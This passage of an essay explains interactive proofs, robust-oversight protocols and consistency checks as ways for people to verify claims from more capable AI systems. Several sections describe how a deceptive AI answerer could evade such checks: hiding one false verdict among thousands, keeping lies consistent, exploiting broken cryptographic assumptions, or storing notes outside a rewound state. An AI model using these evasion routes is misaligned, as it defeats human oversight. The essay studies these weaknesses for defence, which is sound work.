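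All this depends on his not knowing the challenges in advance. If he knew that the first one would be 2, he could send 8X³ + 69X + 69. This would pass her check, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to 69 + 45 = 114, which counts as 13. At X = 2 it equals 69, just like the honest reply, so he could answer honestly from then on and she would accept his false claim. She must therefore keep each challenge secret until she has his reply to the question before it. After that, unlike the wine pourer, she has nothing to hide.

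A 5% chance of error is too high for anything important, but three independent runs reduce it to about one in 8,000. She can also use a larger modulus, such as the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101, which lowers the bound to about two in a billion billion.

The questioner saves little work in this example. But if g had 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, and she would still need only 100 rounds and one value of g. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol's guarantee in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean, so she doesn't have to trust a textbook for it.

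The questioner has to do her own arithmetic correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats her as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. If she calculated the first value as 68 instead of 69, she would reject an honest answerer in the next round.

### Turning logic into arithmetic

Many logical claims can be translated into sums of a polynomial over zeros and ones. Babai, Fortnow and Lund explain how in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. Then "x and y" becomes x times y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Since "x or y" means that x and y are not both false, it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy.

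For example, "(x or y) and not x" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − x). This equals 1 when x is 0 and y is 1, and it equals 0 for the other three settings. Adding up the four values gives 1, which is the number of ways to make the formula true. The claim that a formula can never be true is therefore the claim that its sum is 0, and a questioner can test that with the sum-check protocol. (The modulus has to be larger than the number of terms, or a positive count might wrap around to 0.)

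This helps with the million empty boxes, where pointing was no use. Suppose both parties know a formula that determines which boxes hold a coin. Twenty yes-or-no variables are enough to number the boxes, so the questioner can check in 20 rounds that they are all empty. Once the formula is translated into a polynomial, a single coin changes the polynomial's value at nearly every point she might pick, because two different polynomials with low powers agree at very few points.

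Nearly all of those points are settings such as a = 2, b = 3, which don't correspond to any box. The questioner can evaluate the polynomial at these points because she has the formula. If she could only open boxes, or consult an oracle, she would have no such values to check.

### Back to the chess claim

The claim that White can force mate alternates between "there is a White move" and "for every Black reply". In translation, "for every" multiplies the values for the different options, as "and" does, and "there is" combines them as "or" does. But each step can double the highest power in the polynomial, so after 40 steps the answerer's reply could have a trillion coefficients, far too many for the questioner to read.

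Adi Shamir found a way round this soon after the sum-check protocol appeared. The variables stand for true or false, so they only need to be 0 or 1, and x² equals x for both. Extra rounds can therefore bring the powers back down before they grow. This extended interactive proofs to every problem in PSPACE. They can't go any further, so IP = PSPACE, because a computer with a moderate amount of memory can run through all the possible conversations one at a time and work out how well the best answerer would do.

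Babai and colleagues describe the result in terms of games in which one player tries to establish a claim and the other tries to refute it. A player who moves at random can replace the refuter.

The questioner's random moves are numbers to put into polynomials. If only one line of play defeats White's plan, random chess moves would almost never find it, but it affects the polynomials' result for almost all of the numbers.

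A laptop could easily do her share of the work. If each move is coded in five bits, 20 moves a side take 200 yes-or-no variables. Alexander Shen's simplified version of the protocol then needs about 20,000 rounds, plus some more to keep track of the board.

The answerer has too much to compute. To give the honest replies, he has to combine values from all of the roughly 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, lines of play, including those in which White blunders. An AI system that played superbly and judged correctly that White wins could not do this computation. Completeness guarantees only that an honest answerer with unlimited computing power can convince her, so being right about the position is not enough.

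### Answerers with limited computing power

In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave a method that works when the honest answerer is an ordinary computer. It treats a calculation as a stack of layers, where each layer uses only results from the layer below. The answerer claims an output, and a round of sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below. Repeating this for each layer leaves a claim about the input, which the questioner checks by reading the input herself. The answerer does little more work than the calculation requires, and the questioner's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input.

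*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) sums up the conditions: the calculation must take only moderate time and have few layers, and the layers must follow a regular pattern. Adding up a billion numbers takes only about 30 layers, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number is left. If each of a billion steps needs the result of the step before, there are a billion layers and the method doesn't reduce the questioner's work. A later protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum covers some calculations with many layers, provided they use little memory.

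This is useful for delegated computation, where someone rents a data centre and wants to know that it ran her program correctly. The check can't show whether she chose the right program.

Amit and colleagues apply interactive proofs to machine learning more directly. A user who knows that a model gets 90% of algebra questions right still can't tell whether a particular answer is correct. They propose training *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checking program. The program has to reject wrong answers from any model, so its soundness doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model can prove a correct answer.

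They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Asked about 84 and 30, a model should answer 6 and supply −1 and 3. The checking program confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The equation means that any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

A small language model without this training gave the right answer for 99.8% of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, but offered no proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a model proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded it whenever the program accepted a proof raised this to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples gave the highest rate, 96.0%. All three trained models were right on almost 99% of pairs, so the first left more than a third of its correct answers unproved.

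The experiment is a modest test of the theory, because the proof is a single message, with no questions from the checking program. Each skill also needs its own hand-written program and trained model. The framework extends in principle to any problem in PSPACE, but someone must first define a correct answer exactly, and nobody has done that for good legal advice.

### Why a few yes-or-no answers are not enough

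The wine taster gives one bit of information per glass. This saves the questioner time, but Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, give strong evidence that such short replies can't settle every question. They show that if an answerer can prove the "yes" answers to some question by sending only b bits in total, then an answerer can also prove the "no" answers in a fixed number of rounds, though the questioner's work grows exponentially with b.

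The reason is easiest to see when she asks only one question and never rejects a true claim that the answerer defends honestly. If the claim is false, there must be some question for which she could reject any reply, because otherwise a liar would have a safe reply to every question and would always win. For each reply to that question, some set of coin tosses leads her to ask the question and reject that reply. There are only 2ᵇ possible replies of b bits, so someone can list one such set of coin tosses for each. No such list exists for a true claim, because she never rejects the honest reply, so the list is a written proof that the claim is false. The list has 1,024 entries for 10-bit replies, but for 300-bit replies it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms, and the theorem no longer rules anything out in practice.

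3-SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that every problem in NP translates into it. An answerer can prove a "yes" by giving the solution, which takes one bit per variable. If a handful of bits were enough, "no" answers would have short proofs too, and hardly any theorist believes that they do. So the answerer probably can't send much less than the full solution.

Short replies settle some problems that look hard, including whether two networks differ, but the questioner must keep her coin tosses secret in these cases. Goldreich and Johan Håstad had already shown in 1998 that if she reveals the tosses as she goes, as she does in sum-check, a few bits from the answerer can settle only problems that she could have solved in moderate time without him.

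Cryptography offers a way around the limit. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that an answerer can commit to a long proof by sending a short digital fingerprint of it, then reveal only the few places the questioner asks about. ZKProof (2020) describes later systems that combine such commitments with the sum-check protocol. These systems need very little communication, but they are sound only against an answerer who lacks the computing power to cheat, for instance by finding two different texts with the same fingerprint. That assumption is reasonable for a company that rents out computers, but riskier when the answerer is a much stronger reasoner than anyone who has tried to break the system.

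### Proved limits and conjectured limits

Some of these limits are theorems that don't depend on unproved assumptions. A questioner who tosses no coins can't settle anything outside NP. If she tosses coins and questions one answerer, she can't settle anything outside PSPACE, however powerful he is. The worked example also proves, without such assumptions, that a liar's chance of fooling her is at most 5/101.

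The limit on short replies, by contrast, depends on an unproven assumption. Goldreich and colleagues proved that short replies for 3-SAT would have an unlikely consequence, but nobody has ruled that consequence out. Nobody has even proved that talking to a single answerer ever helps. As Babai and colleagues note, whether P differs from PSPACE remains open, and if they are equal, the questioner could work everything out alone in moderate time.

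Conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in some of the assumptions his field relied on, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His examples included the unique games conjecture and the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture in October 2026. Later that month, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, along with its strong form.

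In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT grows in proportion to the number of variables, *n*. The new algorithms reduce the exponent to roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows only slightly more slowly than *n*, but that is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Hundreds of results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve this problem faster than that" lost their support overnight, though Computational Complexity stresses that this doesn't make their conclusions false. At least one was false, however. It concerned Cluster Editing, the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most *k* links can split a network into separate groups, with all members of a group linked to each other and no links between groups. Researchers had shown that, under the hypothesis, the time needed must grow exponentially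 with *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats this bound.

Most of the other results need only small changes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which rules out algorithms for such logic problems only if the exponent in their running time is a smaller power of the input's length, such as its 0.99th power. For example, the old hypothesis implied that finding a loop through every point of a flat network takes time exponential in about √*n*, or *n* to the power 0.5. The 1990 conjecture implies the same kind of bound for every power below 0.5. This is nearly as strong, but it still depends on an unproven conjecture.

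Refining the new algorithms is unlikely to make them practical, since *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The limit on short replies rests on much weaker assumptions than the refuted hypothesis, and the new algorithms are far from contradicting those assumptions.

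The episode does weaken one common reason for believing such assumptions, that many clever people have tried to refute them and failed. Decades of human failure are weaker evidence about what a much stronger reasoner can do. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists such failures among the reasons for thinking that P and NP differ, but notes that they are not mathematical evidence. The claim that P and NP differ has further support, since a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. According to the post, there is no comparable support for two other popular conjectures, about how fast a computer can find three numbers that add up to zero or the shortest paths through a network.

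If a conjecture is false, the effect on a questioner depends on what she uses it for. If it set a limit on what she could check through short replies, she can check more than theorists thought. If she relies on it to accept short cryptographic proofs, the answerer may discover that it is false before she does and use this to deceive her. The plain sum-check protocol avoids this risk but requires exchanging longer messages.

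## What changes when some steps rest on human judgement

The sum-check protocol ends with a calculation that the questioner does alone. In the example with eight terms, she could work out g(2, 3, 6) because she had the formula for g. Many claims depend on steps that have no formula. Suppose an answerer claims that a contract treats a tenant fairly. Part of the claim is that a careful person would call clause 14 fair, and nobody has written down the rules careful people use to decide that.

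### Why the algebra needs a formula

A computer stores a clause as a string of bits. The person's judgement is a function that takes those bits and returns 1 for "fair" or 0 for "unfair". Sum-check needs the function's value at random points, such as one where the first bit is 2 and the second is 3. No clause has those bits, so the person has nothing to judge.

The function does have a natural mathematical value there, because exactly one polynomial agrees with all of the person's judgements and has no variable raised above the first power. For example, if clauses have only two bits, the polynomial's value at (2, 3) is a weighted sum of the four judgements, counting fair as 1 and unfair as 0. The weights are 2 for 00, −3 for 01, −4 for 10 and 6 for 11. The value is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4 if the person calls only 01 unfair, and 1 if she calls all four fair.

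The questioner therefore needs every judgement to compute a single value of the polynomial. Even if clauses are only 100 bits long, enough for about a dozen letters of text, there are about 10³⁰ possible clauses. The answerer could tell her the value and offer to prove it with another round of sum-check, but at the end of that round she would again have to evaluate the same polynomial at a random point.

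She could replace the person with an AI model trained to imitate them. A model is a long calculation with known numbers, so the algebra works again. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) points to existing proofs that a neural network, even a large language model, computed its output correctly. Such a proof establishes what verdict the model gives on clause 14, but whether a careful person would agree is still a matter of judgement.

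### What a random oracle rules out

Theorists model the person as an oracle. A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The usual test case is a *random oracle*, which answers each new question by coin toss and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. The answers have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to ask.

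IP = PSPACE fails this test. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that with almost every oracle, interactive proofs can settle fewer problems than a computer with a moderate amount of memory. Their example is whether the oracle answers "yes" for an odd number of the strings with *n* bits. The computer asks about each string in turn and only has to remember whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even.

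If *n* is 30, there are about a billion strings. A questioner with time for 1,000 queries has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of asking about a typical string. Changing the oracle's answer for that string would make an odd count even, but she would almost never notice. A liar could then repeat whatever an honest answerer would have told her before the change, and she would believe him almost as often as she would have believed the honest answerer.

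Chang and colleagues proved a similar result for claims that something does not exist. A questioner who has a formula for the contents of a million boxes can confirm in 20 rounds that they are all empty. If the questioner can learn the contents only by querying an oracle, no interactive proof works for claims of this kind in general. *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, for some of these problems, any interactive proof can cover only finitely many of the true claims.

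Short cryptographic proofs don't help either. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that some calculations that consult a random oracle have no proof that can be checked with far fewer queries than the calculation itself makes. This is true even if the questioner can converse with the answerer, and even if she only needs protection from a cheating answerer with limited computing power.

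For example, suppose a calculation's result depends on every one of 10,000 answers from the oracle. A questioner who checks only a few hundred will probably miss any particular one. A cheat can pick one at random and run the honest answerer's program with that answer reversed. The program then produces a convincing proof of the wrong result. This takes hardly any more work than answering honestly, so limiting the cheat's computing power doesn't prevent it.

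### Whether people are like random oracles

The theorems prove that a method can check human judgements with little work only if it exploits a pattern in the judgements or the way the conclusion depends on them. People's judgements do have patterns. For example, someone who calls a clause unfair will probably say the same after a light rewording. The theorems therefore don't prove that human judgements always take a lot of work to check.

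The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has turned this into a rule of thumb, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. The team limits the rule to cases where the checker is something like a person, since other techniques are available if a formal program can do the checking, as with self-proving models. It also allows that someone may find a useful method that breaks the rule, which would be good news because methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. A result that relativises may still be no use in practice, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but leaves out the limits of an AI system's own intuitions.

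I think the rule is a sensible default. We have no formula for what a careful person would say, so a method that assumes one will check something other than that person's judgement.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong judgements

Debate is one way around the obstacle, but it assumes that one of two AI systems argues honestly. Chen and colleagues keep a single answerer and make an assumption about the claim instead. They call a calculation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. Changing an answer may also change later questions, so the definition counts only the answers changed directly.

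They also consider oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The table gives the number of judgements the questioner needs in each case, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, the chance of error is at most 1 in 2^σ.

| Assumption | Judgements she needs | Sound against |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | σ/ε | Any answerer |
| ε-robust, with questions in *d* layers that build on each other | *d*σ/ε | Any answerer |
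| ε-robust, with questions in any arrangement | 1/ε | Answerers with limited computing power |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Answerers with limited computing power |

None of these numbers depends on how many judgements the whole calculation uses. The third row has the simplest protocol:

1. The answerer carries out the whole calculation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. He then commits to this record with a *hash tree*. He computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then fingerprints of pairs of fingerprints, and so on until one is left, which he sends to the questioner.
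2. He proves that he has a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the result he claims. This proof treats the recorded answers as plain data, so ordinary cryptographic methods can handle it.
3. The questioner picks 2/ε entries at random, and he reveals them. For a record of 10,000 entries, 14 further fingerprints are enough to show that an entry belongs to the tree. She puts each of these questions to the oracle herself and rejects if any answer differs.

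If his claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because robustness means that fewer errors could not have changed the result. Each random check therefore has more than an ε chance of finding a wrong answer, and the chance that all 2/ε checks miss is at most about 14%. She can make this chance as small as she likes by running more checks. As in sum-check, he must commit to his answers before he learns what she will ask.

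The first two rows do not rely on cryptography. When questions come in layers, the answerer commits by sending a *checksum* for each layer, a string designed so that no two records close to the true one share it. He can therefore defend at most one record near the truth. The questioner has more to read and compute, however, and this work grows with the size of the calculation.

In the last row, a single query is enough because, as in sum-check, one random point is nearly sure to reveal a false answer. But the oracle has to answer at points that correspond to no real question, and a person can't do that. The method is better suited to a database that someone trustworthy has already turned into a polynomial.

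### Rewinding the answerer

Cryptographic commitments rest on unproven assumptions, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite the AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and an algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem that works only if those results are correct. Their protocol replaces the commitment with rewinding, which requires the questioner to control the machine the answerer runs on. She saves a copy of the AI system's state once it has worked out its record, then restores that copy before asking for each entry she wants to see. The system has no memory of her other questions, so it can't adapt its replies to them, and the replies are as fixed as if it had written them down in advance.

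Guan and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of the image's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The questioner checked the claim that the classifier would guess a particular digit for most choices of six pixels, out of as many as 67 million. The questioner needed about 76 queries to bring the chance of error below one in a trillion.

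The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but the task was easy, because few claims are more robust than a majority vote with a wide margin. The researchers picked images for which the vote was not close, and about 30% of the answers had to change before the result did. The answerer also took about 60 times as long as the plain calculation would have. The guarantee no longer holds if the AI system can store notes anywhere outside the saved copy.

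### Checking 10,000 judgements

Suppose a company has sent 10,000 replies to complaints, and an answerer claims that a careful person would call most of them fair. He hands over a list with a verdict on every reply, and 5,500 of the verdicts are "fair". The list is short enough for a computer to store it and count the verdicts, so no hash tree is needed.

If 5,000 or fewer of the replies are really fair, the claim is false and at least 500 of his verdicts, or 5% of the list, are wrong. The questioner picks 90 replies at random and has a careful person judge them. If the claim is false, the chance that all 90 judgements match his list is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. At ten minutes each, the 90 judgements take 15 hours, while judging all 10,000 would take 42 working weeks. She would still need only 90 if there were ten million replies.

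His list saves her work because she only has to look for mistakes instead of estimating a proportion. If she ignored the list and judged a random sample, she would need about 1,800 replies to tell 55% fair from 50% with similar confidence.

If he instead claims that *every* reply is fair, a single unfair reply makes the claim false, and he has to lie about only that one. Her 90 checks would find it less than 1% of the time. She would have to check 9,900 replies to have a 99% chance of finding it.

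An honest answerer can also fail. In the theory he may consult the oracle as often as the calculation requires, so his record is perfect. An AI system can't ask a person to judge 10,000 replies, since that is the work it is supposed to save, so it has to predict what the person would say. If its predictions are right 98% of the time, 90 checks will turn up at least one mismatch in 84% of cases, and a strict questioner would reject a true claim. She can allow for a few mismatches, but telling an error rate of 2% from one of 5% takes about 800 checks. (This assumes that the person judging makes no mistakes.)

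### Which real questions are robust

Questions about averages, majorities and the general weight of evidence are often robust, such as whether most of a chatbot's answers are polite, or whether one translation reads better than another across a whole book. But they are not robust when the result is close. If the answerer had listed 5,010 replies as fair, ten wrong verdicts would have been enough to make his conclusion false.

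Many of the questions people most want to ask about a powerful AI system are not robust, meaning that a change to one judgement can reverse the answer. Software is secure only if it has no exploitable hole anywhere, and a proof is valid only if every step is. Chiesa and colleagues describe a drug candidate that has to pass every test in a series of laboratory tests. Chen and colleagues open with a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. If all 200 clauses of such a contract are fair, changing the judgement on one of them reverses the verdict.

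The questioner could settle for a weaker claim, such as that no more than 5% of the clauses are unfair. This may be enough for grading thousands of practice contracts while training a model, but it is hardly enough for someone about to sign one. Grading this way might also teach the model that a single bad clause usually goes unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against people's occasional slips but does little against a lying answerer. Suppose five people judge each of the 10,000 replies, and the claim is that every reply is fair. To hide one unfair reply, the answerer must falsify three of the 50,000 judgements, or 0.006%. With one judge per reply, he had to falsify one of 10,000, or 0.01%, so redundancy has made the claim slightly less robust.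 A robust conclusion needs many separate pieces of evidence, so that lies about a few of them make no difference. Researchers who study debate have a related measure, fractional block sensitivity. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet their condition.

If a conclusion depends on every judgement, people can sign their judgements. In the scheme of Chiesa and colleagues, the person judging attaches a digital signature, which the answerer can't forge, to each question and answer. The answerer then gives a short cryptographic proof that he holds a signed answer for every step. This works for any claim, robust or not, and needs no second AI system. For example, an employer could confirm that a doctor's judgements support the conclusion that someone is fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records. Signatures save time for whoever relies on the conclusion,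 but the people who judge still have to make every judgement the first time round.

All these protocols also assume that the questioner knows how the conclusion follows from the judgements, even if she can't do the calculation herself. For the replies to complaints, the conclusion comes from counting the verdicts. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when she doesn't know how the conclusion follows. If an AI system proposes a new theory of what causes a disease, she may not know which judgements would settle whether it is right, and she would have to take the answerer's word for that as well.

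## Checking an answerer's replies against each other

A questioner who can't judge any single reply can ask several related questions and check whether the replies are consistent, as a lawyer does with a witness. Suppose an AI forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knew nothing about football could tell that at least one of these numbers was wrong, though not which one, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage.

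Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use a similar example to introduce a general rule. Sometimes a relation between questions guarantees a relation between their true answers. If the replies don't have that relation, at least one is false. The questioner only has to understand the rule, so the check works however much more the answerer knows.

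### Checking a program with its own answers

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a theory of *program checking* on this idea. A checker receives a question x and a program that may have bugs. It can run the program on x and on other inputs before accepting or rejecting the program's answer to x. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept at least two times in three. If the answer to x is wrong, it may accept at most one time in three. If the program is right about x but wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject.

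A checker exists for programs that decide whether two networks differ in more than their labels. If the program answers that they do, then in each round the checker secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles the labels on a copy of it, and asks the program whether the copy matches the first network.

If the program answers that the networks are the same, the checker makes it produce the matching. The checker marks a point in one network, then tries marking each point in the other until the program answers that the marked networks are still the same. Repeating this for every point gives a complete matching, which the checker can verify link by link.

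Some much harder problems, including the hardest in PSPACE, also have checkers. The honest replies in an interactive proof for such a problem are answers to PSPACE questions, so the checker can translate those questions into instances of the original problem and give them to the program. A program that solved every instance of one of these problems could therefore prove any of its answers, whereas an AI system that is right about one chess position may be unable to prove it.

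### Repairing wrong answers

In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that a questioner can sometimes correct a program's mistakes by asking it other questions. For example, a program that should multiply by 7, modulo 101, might be right on every input except 5. If it always returns 36 instead of 35 for that input, asking the same question again doesn't help.

Multiplying by 7 is *linear*, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. To test the program, the questioner picks x and y at random and checks whether its answers for x, y and x + y satisfy the equation. If she picks 5 and 20, the program returns 36 and 39, which add up to 75, but it returns 74 for 25. Only 298 of the 10,201 pairs reveal the mistake, but 200 random tests would find it more than 99% of the time.

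To correct the value at x, she picks a random number r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). For x = 5 and r = 60, the program returns 51 for 65 and 16 for 60. The difference is 35, which is the right answer. The method fails only if r is 0 or 5, because then she uses the faulty value.

In general, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, its answer for each has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the corrected value has at most a 2% chance of being wrong. If she repeats this five times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, her chance of error falls below one in 12,000.

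She still needs to know that the program is right on most inputs. The linearity test comes close to showing this for functions that take a string of bits and return one bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that if such a function passes a random test with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

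The proof scores the function's agreement with each linear function. The score is 1 if they agree on every input, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. The chance of passing a test is one half plus half the sum of the cubes of the scores. Because the squares of the scores add up to 1, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the highest score. A function that passes 99% of tests must therefore score at least 0.98 with some linear function, and so agree with it on at least 99% of inputs. A function that agrees with every linear function on less than 99% of inputs would pass 460 tests in a row less than 1% of the time.

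The theorem guarantees closeness to *some* linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every linearity test, and the correction method returns its wrong answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second test that remedies this by checking whether the value goes up by the right amount when the input goes up by 1. Here that amount is 7, and the questioner has to know it without asking the program.

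The same method works for multiplying two large numbers modulo a third. The corrector splits each factor into two random parts, asks the program for the four products and adds them up. If the program is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four replies are right at least three times in four. By Warmbrand's formula, about 55 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong result to 1%. The questioner could instead compare the program with a second one, but Warmbrand warns that their programmers may have made the same mistake.

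Correction depends on *random self-reducibility*, which means that the questioner can work out f(x) from the values of f at random points, none of which alone reveals the x she cares about. The program therefore can't be reliable in general and wrong only where it matters to her. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik surveyed the known methods of self-correction in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* (1994), and every method used some form of this property.

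### Questions that other answers don't settle

Cross-checking requires the answer to one question to depend on the answers to others. Andrew Yao introduced the term *coherence* for this in *Coherent functions and program checkers* (Yao, 1990). A yes-or-no problem is coherent if a fast randomised procedure can answer any of its questions by asking an oracle only about the others.

3-SAT is coherent because the questioner can find out whether a list of conditions can all hold by asking about two shorter lists, one with the first variable set to true and the other with it set to false. The full list has a solution exactly when at least one of the shorter lists does.

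If a problem isn't coherent, it has no checker. If it had one, the questioner could run the checker on x twice, pretending first that the program's answer to x is "yes" and then that it is "no", and taking all the other answers from the oracle. The checker would usually accept the true answer and reject the false one, so she would have decided x without asking the oracle about it.

In *Languages that are easier than their proofs*, Beigel, Bellare and colleagues (1991) constructed incoherent problems without relying on any unproved assumption. A computer can solve these problems with about n^(log n) memory for inputs of length n, slightly more than PSPACE allows. They also found incoherent problems in NP, but only by assuming, roughly, that guessing a solution and checking it remains more powerful than ordinary computing for running times as long as a triple exponential, which is a stronger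 assumption than P ≠ NP.

In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) showed that, under similar assumptions about double-exponential time, some problems in NP are harder to prove interactively than to decide. An answerer could answer every question about such a problem correctly and still be unable to prove its answers, even though every correct "yes" has a short proof.

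Theorists designed these problems to be uncheckable, and few questions that people care about look like them. The random oracle is a simpler example, since none of its answers helps to predict another. Some ordinary facts are nearly as isolated. If a witness says a stranger on a train wore a green scarf, there may be nothing to compare the claim with.

Coherence isn't enough for correction either. The shorter lists in the 3-SAT example aren't random, so a program that is wrong on 1% of lists may be wrong on exactly the ones she asks about. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, showed that if questions fixed in advance were enough to correct a program for an NP-complete problem, an infinite hierarchy of complexity classes built on top of NP would collapse, which few theorists believe it does.

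### Consistency tests of AI systems

Fluri and Paleka's group tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers compared its ratings of positions that should be equally good, such as a position without pawns and the same position rotated, or the positions before and after a player's only legal move.

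| Change that shouldn't matter | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.25 | Ratings differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

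In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move it recommended, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force mate. An amateur who could never have found this blunder by studying the position could notice it by comparing the two estimates.

Stronger play made such failures rarer, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine search eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that kept altering positions to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

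The language models of the time did worse on tasks outside chess. When GPT-4 forecast a sporting record for successive years, it sometimes predicted a worse record for a later year, which is impossible. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions, it sometimes became more willing to grant bail after they added a crime to the suspect's criminal record.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, the trader sells it a 60-cent bet on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Forecasters that did better on these checks also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure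 how far their probabilities were from what later happened. Unlike Brier scores, the checks can be run before the outcomes are known.

This makes consistency useful evidence about forecasters in general, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a language model repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 further random samples. These errors don't become rarer as models get larger, but errors that vary between samples do. A questioner who judged answers by whether they were repeated would be most confident in these wrong ones.

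Training a model to be consistent can make it more accurate. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that several methods for improving language models without outside supervision in effect search for the set of answers that is easiest to compress and in which the answers best predict each other. Some of these methods perform as well as training on correct answers. They work if the true answers predict each other better than those in any false set the model could settle on, which is plausible when most of what it has learned is true. But a model trained to be consistent will pass consistency checks more often whether or not its answers are true, so passing them is weaker evidence of accuracy.

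### How a false story can stay consistent

An engine that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all four tests in the table. Like the program that multiplies by 8, it would be perfectly consistent but wrong. Anyone who knows the rules could show this with one outside fact, a checkmate that the engine rates as a draw.

More careful lies are harder to catch. Suppose an answerer rates a drawn position as a win for White, and at each turn only one of Black's 30 replies holds the draw. He can rate the position after that reply as a win too, and do the same for 20 turns. His ratings then conflict with each other at only one place, and a questioner who follows his moves for White and picks Black's replies at random has one chance in 3.5 × 10²⁹ of reaching it. Lies about a linear function are much easier to catch. The false value for 5 conflicts with f(5 + r) − f(r) for 100 of the 101 possible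 values of r. Sum-check works on chess because it turns the claim into polynomials, which have the same kind of structure.

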